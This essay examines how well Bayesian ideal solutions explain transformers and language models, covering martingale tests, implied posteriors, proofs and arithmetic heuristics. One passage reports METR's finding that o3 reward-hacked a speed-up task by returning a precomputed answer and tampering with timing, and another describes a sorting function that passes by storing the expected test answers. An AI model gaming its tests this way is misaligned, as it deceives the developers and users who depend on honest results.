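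We can check this with a short version of the urn game, in which the player sees one ball and predicts the next. We measure error as the squared gap between the prediction and the urn's true proportion of red. A player who always gives 0.5 has an error of 0.25², or 0.0625, with either urn. A Bayesian who starts with even odds gives 0.625 after a red ball and 0.375 after a blue one. If the urn is A, her average error is

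3/4 × 0.125² + 1/4 × 0.375² = 0.047

and by symmetry it is the same if the urn is B. Always giving 0.5 is therefore inadmissible. No prior over these two urns leads to it either, because a red ball and a blue ball can't both leave the urns equally likely.

If we add a third urn that is half red, the player's method of always giving 0.5 becomes admissible. It has no error with this urn, so no other method can do at least as well with all three urns. It is also ideal for a prior that is certain of the third urn.

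The simplest version of the theorem requires a finite list of hypotheses, a stated probability of the data under each one, and a stated loss function. It also allows methods that choose at random between predictions, and it requires the set of achievable losses to include its boundary. With infinitely many hypotheses, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible methods are only limits of Bayesian ones. For example, the least-squares slope is the limit of the ridge slope as the penalty λ shrinks to zero, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior that widens indefinitely. For a single slope with Gaussian noise, the least-squares slope is admissible under squared error, yet no prior whose probabilities add up to 1 produces it.

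The theorem offers little help in explaining a trained network. Training doesn't guarantee that the network is admissible, since another network might do better on every source. If the network is admissible, the theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists, but it could be an absurd one that nobody would have thought of in advance. The theorem also compares methods only by their losses, so it can't distinguish the clerk with the book from the clerk with the tally.

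### The dispute over Bayesian psychology

Psychologists had argued about freely chosen priors long before anyone applied Bayesian models to transformers. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised explaining behaviour by rational analysis alone, with little attention to mental mechanisms or measurements of the environment. They pointed out that Bayes' rule itself explains little in a Bayesian model. On a logarithmic scale it only adds up the support for each hypothesis, so the model's explanation depends mainly on its hypotheses and prior. They wanted psychologists to treat these as claims about what the mind represents and to test them together with claims about mechanism.

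Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that a good fit is weak evidence for a Bayesian model, because a modeller can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the loss function until the model fits the data. They added that researchers seldom compare these models with non-Bayesian alternatives, which often fit about as well.

Griffiths, Chater, Norris and Pouget (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* by distinguishing the Bayesian framework from particular models within it. No single experiment can refute the framework, just as none can refute neural-network modelling as a whole, but a model with a stated prior makes predictions that can be wrong. They added that Bayesian modellers rarely claim that people are close to optimal, or that the brain literally performs Bayesian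 calculations. In their view, the models mostly explain why behaviour makes sense given the problem people face. Bowers and Davis answered that many Bayesians do appear to make claims about optimality and mechanism, and questioned the value of the more modest explanations.

The reply works well against anyone who thinks a Bayesian model must describe an algorithm, but less well against the complaint about flexibility, because a model of behaviour can also be tuned to fit. Researchers who study small transformers can avoid this problem because they generate the training data and so know the prior before training begins. Those who study large language models are in much the same position as psychologists. For example, when GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", we could explain the error only by adjusting the prior afterwards.

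### The martingale test

One test can count against a Bayesian account of exchangeable data without our knowing the prior. After three heads and a tail, the ideal predictor for the bent coins gives heads a probability of 2/3. If the next toss is heads, this rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, it falls to 4/7. The predictor expects heads with a probability of 2/3, so on average its next prediction will be

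2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3

which is where it started. Statisticians call a sequence of numbers a martingale if the expected next value always equals the current one. For exchangeable data, the predictions of any Bayesian form a martingale, whatever her prior. If she already expected her prediction to rise after the next toss, she should have given a higher one to begin with.

Suppose instead that a network gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, then gives the following toss a 0.8 chance if the next one is heads and 0.6 if it is tails. Before either toss, the chance of heads it implies for the following toss is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.6, or about 0.73. No prior over coins allows this to differ from 2/3, because the network has the same evidence about both tosses.

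In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the test to Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three experiments with simple artificial data. They let each model extend a sequence by sampling from its own predictions, then checked whether the predictions drifted on average. The models satisfied the martingale property in some settings over short extensions, but their predictions drifted over longer ones.

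Falck and colleagues call the drift "introspective hallucination", because the model's predictions change even though the only new data are its own outputs. They give the example of a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients is irrelevant by design, but if the model violates the martingale property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it fills in that patient first or last.

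They also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrinks as it should with more data. A Bayesian's posterior over a coin's bias has a standard deviation of 0.18 after three heads and one tail, and 0.07 after 30 heads and 10 tails. They found that the language models' uncertainty didn't follow the Bayesian pattern, and concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

That conclusion holds for a Bayesian who knows that the data are exchangeable. It is less clear that it holds for one predicting text, where order usually matters. She might suspect that a list of heads and tails came from a Markov chain, or from a person making up tosses, in which case her predictions could drift too. Her posterior probability for each hypothesis would still be a martingale, but her next-token predictions need not be. Falck and colleagues can fairly respond that many Bayesian theories of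 in-context learning assume independent examples, and that a user who knows the order is irrelevant needs a model that ignores it.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a predictor is Bayesian either. Suppose a predictor's probability of heads starts at 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after heads and towards 0 after tails. Its average next prediction always equals its current one, so it passes the test exactly. But it predicts 0.48 after heads-tails and 0.52 after tails-heads, whereas any prior over coins would give the same prediction for both orders.

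### Recovering what a transformer believes

Comparing single predictions can also hide differences between priors. Before any tosses, a Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair and one who considers every bias equally likely both give heads a probability of 0.5. After one head, the first stays at 0.5 and the second moves to 2/3.

Aswadi and colleagues give an example from regression with two weights. The only data point has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1, so the weights should add up to about 1. A Gaussian prior gives a posterior with a single peak, centred on a half for each weight. A prior that expects some weights to be zero gives a posterior with the same average but a different shape. If the next inputs are 1 and −1, both posteriors predict 0 on average, but the Gaussian one makes values near 0 the most likely, while the other has a peak on each side of 0. A researcher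 who compared only average predictions, as is common in studies of regression, would miss this difference.

Aswadi and colleagues estimate the prior and posterior implied by a transformer's predictions by having it generate long continuations. For a coin, they record the proportion of heads in each completed sequence. If the transformer's predictions are exchangeable, these proportions are approximately samples from its implied posterior over the bias. Starting with an empty prompt gives the implied prior. They tested this on a transformer trained on coins with every bias equally common. The recovered prior was close to uniform, and after a prompt with 5 heads and 27 tails, the recovered posterior closely matched the exact one.

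They then repeated earlier experiments on urns, regression and Markov chains. The implied posterior showed the familiar shift from the memorising to the generalising predictor as the number of training tasks grew. In the urn task, this shift was visible in the posterior but not in the next-token predictions after 16 draws, so the method reveals something that comparing single predictions can miss.

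When Aswadi and colleagues gave a regression transformer trained on eight tasks a prompt from a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither predictor's. They could not tell whether the transformer's posterior really differs from both or whether its generated sequences were too far from exchangeable for the method to work. They have not verified the method's conditions for any of their transformers, and the drift in language models shows that this is a real concern.

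The paper discusses the beliefs a transformer has "internalized", but its method uses only generated tokens. The method is a more demanding test of the outputs, but the clerk with the book would still pass it if her book were long enough.

### Tests with known posteriors

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built "Bayesian wind tunnels", which are tasks where they could calculate the exact posterior and a network couldn't have memorised the answers.

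In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. The network is given some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new input. Every unused output is equally likely, so if 16 pairs are known, each of the remaining four outputs has a probability of 1/4, and the prediction has an entropy of 2 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, and each training sequence uses a new one.

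In another task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. The network receives the model's probabilities at the start and must then track the hidden state. In a third task, which tests recall, the network sees pairs of tokens and must later give the partner of one of them. Agarwal and colleagues compared a transformer with an LSTM, an MLP and Mamba, a recurrent network in which the current input controls what the network keeps in memory. The table gives the average error in the entropy of each network's predictions, in bits, and its recall accuracy.

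| Network | Secret code | Hidden Markov model | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | At chance |

A separate transformer, tuned for hidden Markov models, had an entropy error of only 0.000075 bits. Different predictions can have the same entropy, though. For example, a prediction of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B has the same entropy as the reverse. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions too, and found that they agreed closely.

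These tests give strong evidence about outputs, and they show that the ideal doesn't automatically fit every network. The LSTM learned the secret codes but did no better than the MLP on hidden Markov models. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the LSTM can accumulate evidence about something fixed but didn't learn to update its estimate of something that changes. They limit this conclusion to the training methods they used.

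The tests are weaker evidence about how the networks work. There are too many secret codes to memorise, but a network can make ideal predictions without representing any complete code, by ruling out the outputs already used and dividing the probability equally among the rest. The paper also describes the target in the hidden Markov task in two ways, as the next symbol and as the hidden state. A network trained to predict the hidden state has to output a posterior over states, so finding one inside it would be unsurprising.

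We can learn more about the algorithm by testing it on longer sequences. The tuned transformer was trained on sequences with 20 predictions. Its error rose to 0.0125 bits with 30 predictions and to 0.029 bits with 50. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth increase as strong evidence of a recursive procedure that works at any position. But the error at 30 was already more than 160 times the error at 20, so the procedure can't be an exact update that the transformer repeats.

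They also trained a version with no attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at the training length, but 0.56 at 30 predictions and 1.79 at 50. Two networks can therefore both fit the ideal very closely at the training length, even if one uses a method that soon becomes inaccurate at longer lengths.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked inside the networks. Removing any layer from the secret-code transformer increased its error more than tenfold. This shows that every layer matters, but not what each one computes. In Mamba, the final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. Linear regression on the activations recovered 40% of the variation in the posterior's entropy, compared with 0.4% for the LSTM. So some information about the posterior can be read linearly from Mamba's activations, but less than its accurate outputs might suggest. Agarwal and colleagues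 use strong language about exact inference, but they state that their claim is about the function from inputs to outputs.

### What the proofs establish

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study networks that learn a function from examples in the prompt. Their starting point is the result we used earlier for squared error:

average error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

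The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the ideal one. The posterior variance is the error that remains even for the ideal predictor. For our coin, the posterior variance after three heads and a tail is 0.032. A network that estimates the bias as 3/4 instead of 2/3 has a Bayes gap of 0.007, so its total error is 0.039.

This equation holds for any predictor, including a bad one, so it can't show that a network performs Bayesian inference. The substantial result is an upper limit on the Bayes gap after training. If the network learns m features from N training prompts with p examples each, the limit is roughly proportional to

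m^(−2α/d) + m ÷ (pN) + 1 ÷ N

where d is the number of values in each example and α measures how smoothly the ideal prediction varies with the examples. More features let the network approximate the ideal more closely, but it then needs more data to learn them. Longer prompts reduce the middle term but not the last one, because they provide no new tasks.

The proof covers only a simplified transformer that encodes each example separately, takes an unweighted average of the results, and decodes that average. It also assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest training loss. The averaging makes the network ignore the order of the examples, as the ideal Bayesian solution does, so part of the agreement comes from the network's design. The network could produce Bayesian outputs without computing each posterior from the previous one.

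Wakayama and Suzuki also trained an ordinary transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions. It closely matched an ideal predictor that had to infer which kind of function it was seeing, and after about three examples it was often nearly as accurate as an ideal predictor that already knew. The Bayes gap generally shrank with more prompts or longer ones. A formula that used both N and p explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas with only one of them explained 3% or less. These experiments support the general pattern for ordinary transformers, but the proof doesn't extend to them.

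Similarly, Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, claim that a simplified version of networks like Mamba converges to the Bayesian ideal on a family of problems with a moving hidden state. If the problem's parameters are known, they can choose weights that make the network's internal state equal the estimate of a Kalman filter, the standard Bayesian method for tracking such a state. This shows that the network could compute by Bayesian updating. To show that training leads to the ideal, they assume that the network is expressive enough and that training finds the best possible weights. These are the assumptions most in doubt for a real network.

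### Using the ideal to predict mistakes

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measure transformers against the Bayesian ideal without assuming that the transformers perform Bayesian inference. They derive the ideal from the training distribution, calculate what it would do on an unfamiliar test, and then give the same test to a transformer with its weights fixed.

Some of the training data resemble a sequence of playing cards from a deck with eight suits and eight ranks. The next suit depends only on the current suit, and the next rank only on the current rank. Each sequence has its own transition probabilities. An ideal predictor learns two 8 × 8 tables, which takes far less data than learning one 64 × 64 table.

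In one test, Feder and Urbanke randomly relabelled all 64 cards, so the suits and ranks no longer followed separate patterns. The ideal for the training data still assumes that they do, so it should keep making errors however long the sequence is. For one group of sources, they calculated that the ideal's loss should settle at 2.237 bits per token above that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. After 1,024 tokens, the excess was 2.299 bits for the ideal and 2.309 for the transformer. This close match in errors is more persuasive than agreement on ordinary sequences, where any good predictor would have a low loss.

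In another test, the transition tables changed partway through. One new table added 0.173 bits to the loss, and two added 0.350, close to the expected 0.345. But as Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that treats suits and ranks separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The result confirms that the transformer treated suits and ranks separately, but it doesn't show that it handled either one in a Bayesian way.

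Two further tests used sequences in which all the tokens share some underlying tendencies in what follows them. When a token first appears, the predictor has no record of what follows it, but it can still learn from what followed other tokens. In the hardest condition, after 64 tokens, a predictor that used only token frequencies did 0.211 bits worse than the ideal predictor, while the transformer did 0.012 bits worse. Feder and Urbanke also calculated when using the order of the tokens as well as their frequencies should help. In one condition, using order improved the ideal predictor's predictions by 0.262 bits and the transformer's by 0.263. When the tokens were independent, looking for patterns in their order made both predictors slightly worse.

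Two transformers trained on coin tosses provide a direct test of the effect of the prior. One was trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other on coins whose biases were spread evenly from 0 to 1. On 256 tosses of coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding difference between the two ideal Bayesian solutions was 2.290 bits.

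The ideal Bayesian solution to a task can also be a wrong description of a transformer trained on that task, as it was for small transformers on a harder task. In this task, the assignment of labels to pairs changed with every sequence, so the predictor had to discover which labels belonged together. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal solution had an excess loss of 0.038 bits. Two-layer transformers had excess losses of 0.134 and 0.143 bits, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits.

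Feder and Urbanke write that "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation", and they don't claim to have found the algorithm. For future tests, they suggest a design that learns which observations to select, accumulates them exactly, and then uses the source family's own formula to turn the totals into a prediction.

### From states to updates

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) meta-trained recurrent networks on prediction and bandit problems with known ideal solutions. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates. The researchers compared the trained agents with the ideal ones in both outputs and internal states, and found that the two behaved much alike.

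To compare the states, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if we can translate between their states so that, when both receive the same inputs, the states continue to correspond and the outputs agree. They trained a small network to do the translation and found that one agent could approximately simulate the other.

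This comes closer to a test of updating than recovering a posterior at a single moment, because the correspondence has to hold as the data arrive. But translating from states to the posterior isn't enough to show updating. We can translate the record of the clerk with the book into a tally of reds over blues after every ball, and that doesn't show that she updates a posterior. We can't translate the tally back into her record, because the tally doesn't contain the order of the balls. If translation works in both directions, the network keeps roughly the information in the posterior and nothing else, which is much better evidence that its state changes amount to Bayesian updates. Even then, a flexible translator can make two calculations correspond when they look very different.

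Editing a network's state could test updating more directly. After two reds, suppose we change the network's internal probability for urn A from 0.9 to 0.5 and then show it another red ball. A network that updates its stored posterior should move to 0.75 for urn A and give the next red a probability of 0.625. A network that recomputes from all the balls it was shown will count three reds, reach 0.96 for urn A, and give the next red a probability of 0.73. Balcells and colleagues edited belief states in large language models and changed the next predictions, which shows that the models use the edited information but not that they would carry the edited belief forward and update it.

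A recurrent network has to carry information forward in its state, whereas a transformer can attend to every earlier token. The one-layer transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues studied attended to earlier tokens, and although their activations contained belief states, they never used one belief state to calculate the next.

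## When does an ideal solution say little about a network?

Ideal solutions have so far worked best for explaining small transformers, each trained on one task with data from a source the researchers chose. Researchers rarely have either advantage with large language models. Even when the problem is as clear as addition, the ideal solution may reveal little about how a model solves it.

### Which problem does a post-trained model solve?

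Ku and colleagues start from the training objective. This works well for next-token prediction, but current models usually go through more training afterwards. Developers may ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second network to predict those preferences, and use its scores as rewards. They may also reward the model for completing tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests.

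Training a network with rewards can change the ideal solution. Suppose we train a transformer on the urn game and then reward it for naming the colour of the next ball, with 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. After two reds, the ideal for next-token prediction gives red a probability of 0.7. Sampling answers with that probability would make the transformer right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while always answering "red" would make it right 70% of the time, so the ideal for the reward gives red a probability of 1. The evidence about the urn hasn't changed, but a researcher who expected 0.7 would wrongly conclude that the transformer had become overconfident.

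Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained predictions. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence of the new probabilities q from the pretrained probabilities p, the best choice is

q(y) proportional to p(y) × e^(r(y) ÷ β)

where r(y) is the average reward for answer y. In the urn game, r is 0.7 for red and 0.3 for blue, so a β of 0.2 gives red a probability of about 0.95. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior. An answer that was improbable after pretraining needs a larger reward to catch up, which may be one reason why o1 still did better when the right answer was probable text.

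The coded reward can also differ from the task its designers intended. Suppose they want a function that sorts lists, and they reward the model if its function passes 20 tests. A function that sorts any list earns the full reward, but so does one that stores the 20 expected answers. Both are ideal for the coded reward, but only the first is ideal for the intended task. A user may have a third standard, such as code that a colleague can easily maintain.

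The ideal solution to the intended task can be a poor guide to what a model will do, even if the model can describe that task correctly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. In one attempt, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked whether this kind of behaviour matched the user's intentions, o3 said it didn't. METR's score wasn't the reward that OpenAI used in training, so the case doesn't prove what caused the behaviour.

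Someone who prefers to start from the problem can reply that an analysis of the coded reward predicts reward hacking. If the designers had asked what would get the highest score, they might have found the loophole before training. Researchers can also state several ideals in advance and test which one fits the model's behaviour. This is a good reply as long as they don't pick the ideal after seeing the results, which would give them the same freedom as picking a prior afterwards.

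Another option is to analyse a smaller problem. Cooper and Peebles point out that Marr asked what the retina computes, rather than what the whole animal does. Researchers could ask what problem one circuit in a language model solves. But Cooper and Peebles add that we can't explain why a part should do its job well without first explaining why the system has that part, so researchers would still have to answer the question about the whole model.

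### Two predictors with the same training loss

Even when everyone agrees on the training objective, it constrains a network only in the contexts that occur in training. Suppose every game in our training data begins with the word "day". One predictor ignores this word and plays the urn game perfectly. Another plays just as well after "day" but swaps its probabilities for red and blue if a game begins with "night".

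| Context | First predictor's probability of red | Second predictor's probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| Day, then two reds | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Day, then two reds and a blue | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Night, then two reds | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Night, then two reds and a blue | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Both predictors have the lowest possible training loss, and no amount of extra data from day games will separate them. Bayes' rule doesn't help either. The training data are equally likely whether night games follow the same rules or reverse the colours, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If a Bayesian starts out thinking that the same rules are nine times as likely as reversed colours, she will give red a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 after "night" and two reds. Her answer depends on her prior about night games, and we can't learn the network's corresponding bias from the training data.

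Including a few night games in training helps only a little. Suppose one game in a million is a night game, and the colours follow the same rules at night. After two reds, the second predictor's mistake raises the loss in a night game by 0.49 bits, which adds about 0.0000005 bits to the average loss. Giving red a probability of 0.701 instead of 0.7 in day games adds about seven times as much. So correcting that tiny error in day games would reduce the average loss more than stopping the predictor from getting every night game backwards.

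This matters for claims about safety in rare situations. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and it almost always does so in training, that supports a claim about similar requests, but we can't infer from it what the model will do with a kind of request that never appeared. Passing tests has a similar limit. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in situations of that kind is below about one in a thousand. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, we would need about 3 million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the situations the model will face.

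In practice, networks don't generalise arbitrarily. The second predictor needs an extra rule for the word "night", and a network with a bias towards simple solutions probably wouldn't learn a rule that never lowers its loss. When Feder and Urbanke relabelled the cards, their transformers even matched the ideal predictor's errors, although such sequences would almost never occur in training. So an ideal solution can sometimes predict a network's behaviour well beyond the usual training examples.

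But this reply depends on the network's inductive bias, which we have to measure separately. Feder and Urbanke's varied training sequences forced their transformers to handle unfamiliar probabilities, but McCoy and Griffiths's distilled network still failed on long strings of A's and B's.

Looking inside the network could help with the night games, because only the second predictor needs information from the first word to predict a ball. Activation patching could reveal this difference, but researchers would first have to suspect that the word matters, and nobody can list every rare feature of a situation that a language model might respond to.

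### Addition by rules of thumb

Arithmetic problems are clearly defined, and the ideal answer to "226 − 68 =" is 158. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models get such answers. They concluded that the models combine many rules of thumb, which the paper calls a "bag of heuristics", rather than using a general method or a memorised table of sums.

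They looked most closely at Llama3-8B, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. They first used activation patching on problems the model solved correctly, and found a circuit with most of the MLPs and only a few attention heads. When they replaced the activations of everything else with averages, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by its score for the right answer. The attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position. Linear probes could recover the answer there from about layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the later MLPs probably produce it.

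Nikankin and colleagues also examined individual neurons, the units inside an MLP. About 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the right answers. Many respond to patterns a person can recognise. One neuron is active in subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one number in the problem, such as whether it is even, and often pass this information on rather than favouring particular answers.

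An invented example shows how rules like these can pick out one number. Suppose each of four rules adds a point to every answer that fits it:

| Rule | 158 | 160 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer is between 130 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The answer is even | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Only 158 fits all four rules, though no single rule identifies it. If the last-digit rule fails, 158 ties with 160, and if the second range rule fails, it ties with 168.

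To test whether the model depends on such rules, Nikankin and colleagues sorted its important neurons by rule, and could classify 91% of them. They then disabled the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems to which that rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than on other problems. The model still solved many of these problems, partly because other rules also favoured the right answer. In another test, disabling neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

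The rules also develop gradually. Nikankin and colleagues studied copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training and found the same kinds of rules in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. Disabling 25 relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage they tested. They found no sign that the model had started with a different method and later replaced it.

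Studies from 2025 describe a less fragmented mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models rotate numbers on dials, and their proposal covers two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism, because a neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be responding to a position on the ten-number dial. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such features for addition but consider them only part of the mechanism.

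Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths that Claude uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit. If the rough estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the standard school method of carrying the 1.

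Correct arithmetic has no errors, so using it as the ideal couldn't have predicted any of the models' errors. The ideal for predicting text is more useful, because it implies that an imperfect network should do worse when the answer is an uncommon number, as GPT-4 did when counting letters. But this ideal gives us no reason to expect a wrong answer to have the right last digit or to be off by exactly ten, so we need the rules to predict those patterns.

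Even the rules only partly explain the errors. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail when too few of its rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, these neurons gave the right answer a little less support in total. This shows where the failure occurs but doesn't predict which sums will go wrong.

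Still, correct arithmetic helped researchers find the rules. To classify a neuron as responding to answers between 150 and 180, a researcher has to know the right answer to each problem. The ideal also explains why such different rules all favour 158, which would otherwise look like a coincidence. Nikankin and colleagues warn that they defined the rule types themselves, so they may have missed rules that people find hard to recognise, and that a model that treats each digit as a separate token might use another method.

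### When the ideal is too expensive

Some problems have an ideal solution that no network could compute. If a cause has 300 features that can each be present or absent, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Some problems have a shortcut, like the clerk's tally in the urn game, but many don't. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so we already know it will fall short of the ideal on problems without a shortcut, but we still need a way to predict how.

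Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose one for human minds. They extend Anderson's rational analysis by including the mind's own limits in the problem. The theorist begins with the ideal solution, then specifies which basic operations the mind can perform and what each one costs. The next step is to work out which procedure makes the best use of those operations, meaning the one with the highest value of

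average value of the result − average cost of reaching it

The theorist then tests and revises the model, as in Anderson's method. But the result is a hypothesis about the algorithm, whereas ordinary rational analysis predicts only behaviour.

In the urn game, urn A has a posterior probability of 0.9 after two reds, so a player who always guesses urn A at that point will be right 90% of the time. Suppose our player can't calculate this probability, but each time she imagines an urn, there is a 0.9 chance that it is urn A. She imagines one, three or five urns and guesses whichever urn she imagined most often. A right guess is worth 1 point, and imagining each urn takes time and effort.

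| Urns imagined | Chance of a right guess | Points after a cost of 0.01 each | Points after a cost of 0.03 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.810 | 0.790 |
| 3 | 0.878 | 0.848 | 0.788 |
| 5 | 0.893 | 0.843 | 0.743 |

At the lower cost, she should imagine three urns. At the higher cost, she should imagine only one, even though she will then guess urn B 10% of the time. An observer who knew only the ideal solution would think these guesses were irrational. People behave like this when they choose repeatedly between two options that sometimes pay out. They tend to choose each option about as often as it pays, instead of always choosing the better one. Lieder and Griffiths cite a similar analysis of how many cases a person should imagine before making such a choice.

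Resource-rational analysis doesn't require people to work out the best procedure for themselves. Evolution and learning have mostly done that already, though perhaps imperfectly. For a network, training would play this role. Piotrowski and colleagues' account of attention, which combined Bayes' rule with the limits of an attention layer, is a good example of the approach, although they don't call it resource-rational.

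Computational resources are harder to specify for a network than for a person. A person who thinks for longer loses time, but a transformer's forward pass takes about the same amount of computation for hard and easy problems. The main limits are the numbers of layers, heads and units. For models that reason before answering, the number of reasoning tokens is a more natural measure of resource use, particularly if developers penalise long answers in training.

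Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, had already objected to earlier work of this kind, which treated people as approximating Bayesian inference with limited capacity. Love argues that people fall short of the ideal for many other reasons too. In some learning and decision tasks, more capacity or more deliberate thinking makes performance worse. In some of these tasks, people also differ because of how they approach the problem rather than how much they can hold in mind. The effects of ageing, brain injury and disease are too varied to reduce to a single quantity, such as the number of cases a person imagines.

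Similar evidence exists for networks. When Gibson and colleagues trained transformers on about 94 chains, only some generalised. All the transformers had the same capacity and the same ideal solution, so the difference must have come from their starting weights or the course of their training. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that language models may also learn simple arithmetic rules early and then keep strengthening them. If so, a model could be stuck with a poor method even though it has the capacity for a better one.

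Lieder and Griffiths allow for several kinds of limit, including limited experience of the environment. They present their approach as a way to generate and test hypotheses, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. For instance, they report that in perceptual judgements people gather more evidence than the best tradeoff between speed and accuracy requires, whereas a simple limit on capacity would lead us to expect them to gather too little.

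This flexibility is a weakness, because a theorist can always explain a failed prediction by adding another limit. Cooper and Peebles describe an experiment in which people learned to diagnose imaginary patients. Three very different models, one of them Bayesian, reproduced the main results once the researchers had added suitable biases, noise or forgetting to each. A limit is therefore more convincing if we can measure it independently or change it.

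Researchers can test whether limited capacity causes a problem more easily in networks than in people. When Piotrowski and colleagues gave their transformers a second attention head, for example, the predicted problem disappeared. If the problem had remained, they would have had to look for a cause other than capacity.

### Where should an explanation begin?

Cognitive scientists have also argued about whether to start with an ideal solution. In *Letting structure emerge*, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) criticised Griffiths and other Bayesian modellers for deciding what problem the mind solves before studying its mechanisms. They argue that an ideal solution to the wrong problem can mislead us. They say they give equal weight to function, algorithm and implementation, so they don't reject functional explanations.

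Their main example is a mistake that babies make at 8 to 10 months old. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy under one lid, A, and lets the baby find it, then hides the toy under another lid, B, while the baby watches. After a short delay, the baby reaches for A. Psychologists traditionally explained this by saying that babies don't yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. In Bayesian terms, the babies would lack the right hypothesis or give it a low prior probability.

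McClelland and colleagues prefer a model of how the baby plans a reach. Seeing the toy at B activates a plan to reach there, but the activation fades during the delay, while the memory of earlier reaches strengthens the plan to reach for A. The model predicts that babies will sometimes reach back to A even when there is no toy, and that they will stop making the mistake if a change of posture makes the two reaches feel different. Experiments confirmed both predictions, neither of which follows from a theory about what babies believe about objects.

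A Bayesian could reply that the theorist chose the wrong problem, and that remembering earlier reaches is usually a sensible way to plan the next one. McClelland and colleagues would object that theorists can find a rational analysis for any behaviour after observing it. The model of reaching predicted the results, and it is hard to see how anyone would have found the right functional explanation without it.

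In one experiment, people learned which events tend to follow others. They could reason correctly about causes when they had plenty of time to make predictions, but when they had to respond very quickly, they seemed to learn by gradually strengthening associations, as a simple network does. The probabilities were the same in both versions, and so was the ideal solution, so it can't explain the difference.

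Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, show what can go wrong at the implementation level. They applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They had a complete wiring diagram and could simulate all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers already know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' results against that knowledge.

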